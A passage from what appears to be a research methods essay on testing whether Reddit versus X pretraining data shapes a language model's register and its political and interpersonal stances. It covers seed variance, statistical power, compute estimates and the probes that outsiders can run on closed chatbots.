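4. Train several models per arm, with a new random seed and a new draw of threads each time.
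5. Test each model, give all of them identical post-training, and test them again.

Matching excludes topics that people discuss only on Reddit, so the result applies to the topics the sites share. Matching on length also removes any effect that works through length, which matters most for X, where posts are short. To measure the effect of adding X data as it is, a researcher should run a second version without matching on length.

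The experiment needs one main outcome for each thing a model might pick up, chosen before training starts:

| Outcome | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Register | 1,000 open writing prompts that don't mention any site | Biber's involved features minus informational ones |
| Interpersonal stance | Replies to 400 hostile comments from neither source | Percentage that agree |
| Policy stance | Requests to write about 50 contested issues, as in IssueBench | Percentage left-leaning minus percentage right-leaning |

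The hostile comments should come in pairs that express the same contempt from the left and from the right. Otherwise a model that has learned only the site's politics would seem to have learned its manners as well. Elbouanani and colleagues took a similar precaution by having simulated users with different politics defend the same position. Their models still accepted the left-wing users' arguments more often, by 13.6 points.

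Baheti and colleagues' classifiers were poor at recognising agreement, so people who don't know which arm a reply came from should judge it, at least for a sample. Models this small also write badly, so a useful backup is to write an agreeing and a disagreeing reply in advance and compare the probabilities the model gives them. Magnusson and colleagues found that such probabilities were often more informative than right-or-wrong scores in small models.

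The experiment needs a moderate amount of compute. Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, which here gives 6 × 10²⁰ operations per run. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 417 hours for each run. Sixteen runs would take about 6,700 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what the Olmo 3 attribution study used.

### How many runs are enough

Training runs differ by more than many researchers allow for. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes. Overall accuracy was similar from run to run, but the models often chose different answers to the same questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were clear outliers. Scores for gender bias also varied widely, which the researchers attribute to unreliable tests.

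Training on more text doesn't eliminate differences between runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the starting parameters changed. An effect can also reverse from one seed to another. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), an extra stage of training changed a grammar score by −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs on most of their benchmarks, and measures of stance could well be noisier.

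Suppose that the models trained on Reddit agree with 24% of hostile comments and the others with 20%, and that the standard deviation between runs is 3 points in each arm. With n runs per arm,

t = difference / (standard deviation × √(2/n))

| Runs per arm | t | Needed for significance at 5% | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.8 | −2.8 to 10.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | −0.4 to 8.4 |
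| 8 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 to 7.2 |

The same 4-point difference is not significant with five runs per arm but is with eight. Even eight runs per arm give only about a 70% chance of a significant result if the true effect is 4 points, and reaching 80% takes ten. Testing three outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by three, to 1.7%. The eight-run result has a p-value of about 1.8%, so it narrowly fails the corrected test.

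More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. With one run per arm, a researcher could test each model on a million comments and measure its agreement rate almost perfectly. But if the platform had no effect, the two models would still differ by 4 points or more about a third of the time. Elbouanani and colleagues give their 14-point shift a narrow confidence interval, but they calculated it from the variation between test questions, so it doesn't cover differences between training runs. Those differences alone are unlikely to produce a shift that large, though they might have produced a 4-point one.

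Runs that continue pretraining from one starting model will usually vary less, because they share most of their training. Fewer runs may then be enough, but the result applies to that starting model. Repeating the experiment on a second starting model would be a better use of money than adding many more runs to the first.

### What outsiders can test

People without access to a closed model's training can still rule out some explanations. They can turn off live search, as Convovo's researchers did with Grok, to see whether an answer depends on what the model has just looked up. They should use the same prompt with search on and off, and collect several answers to each question.

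Varying the prompt shows how stable a model's stance is. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) keeps the policy question the same and changes the political signals around it, using terms that one side prefers, a slanted premise, or a short biography of the user. If the answers follow these signals, the model is at least partly adapting to the user. Responses to the slanted premise are the hardest to interpret, because a model may be agreeing with the premise rather than the policy.

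*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five ways of prompting nine models on 24 issues. Some stances changed with the prompt, but many did not. Switching the prompt's language was especially effective at changing them, which the researchers take as a sign that pretraining data shapes stances. The effect could equally reflect post-training, which may also differ between languages.

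Comparing base and chat versions comes closest to separating the stages of training, but it requires a developer to release both, which few do for closed models. The comparison can also mislead, because much of the apparent difference in opinions or manners could come from the base model drifting off topic. When Rosser and Lee rated whether answers were usable at all, their partly trained Olmo 3 passed 14.5% of the time, compared with 98% for the published assistant. For some behaviours, the difference between the partly trained model and their tuned version disappeared when they started the former's answer with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers. But starting with "Okay," didn't make it refuse harmful requests any more often.

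| Test | What it can show | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Search on and off | The effect of live search | Pretraining, post-training and hidden instructions |
| Different prompts | How much the answer depends on wording or on the user | Where a stable stance came from |
| Base and chat versions | The effect of post-training | The sources within pretraining |

If a chatbot leans left with search off, however the questions are worded, and its base version does too, the lean probably comes from pretraining. Reddit posts, news sites and text written by older models all remain possible sources. They often express similar views, so no set of questions can separate their effects. To do that, someone has to change the training text and retrain the model, and only the developer can do this for a closed model.
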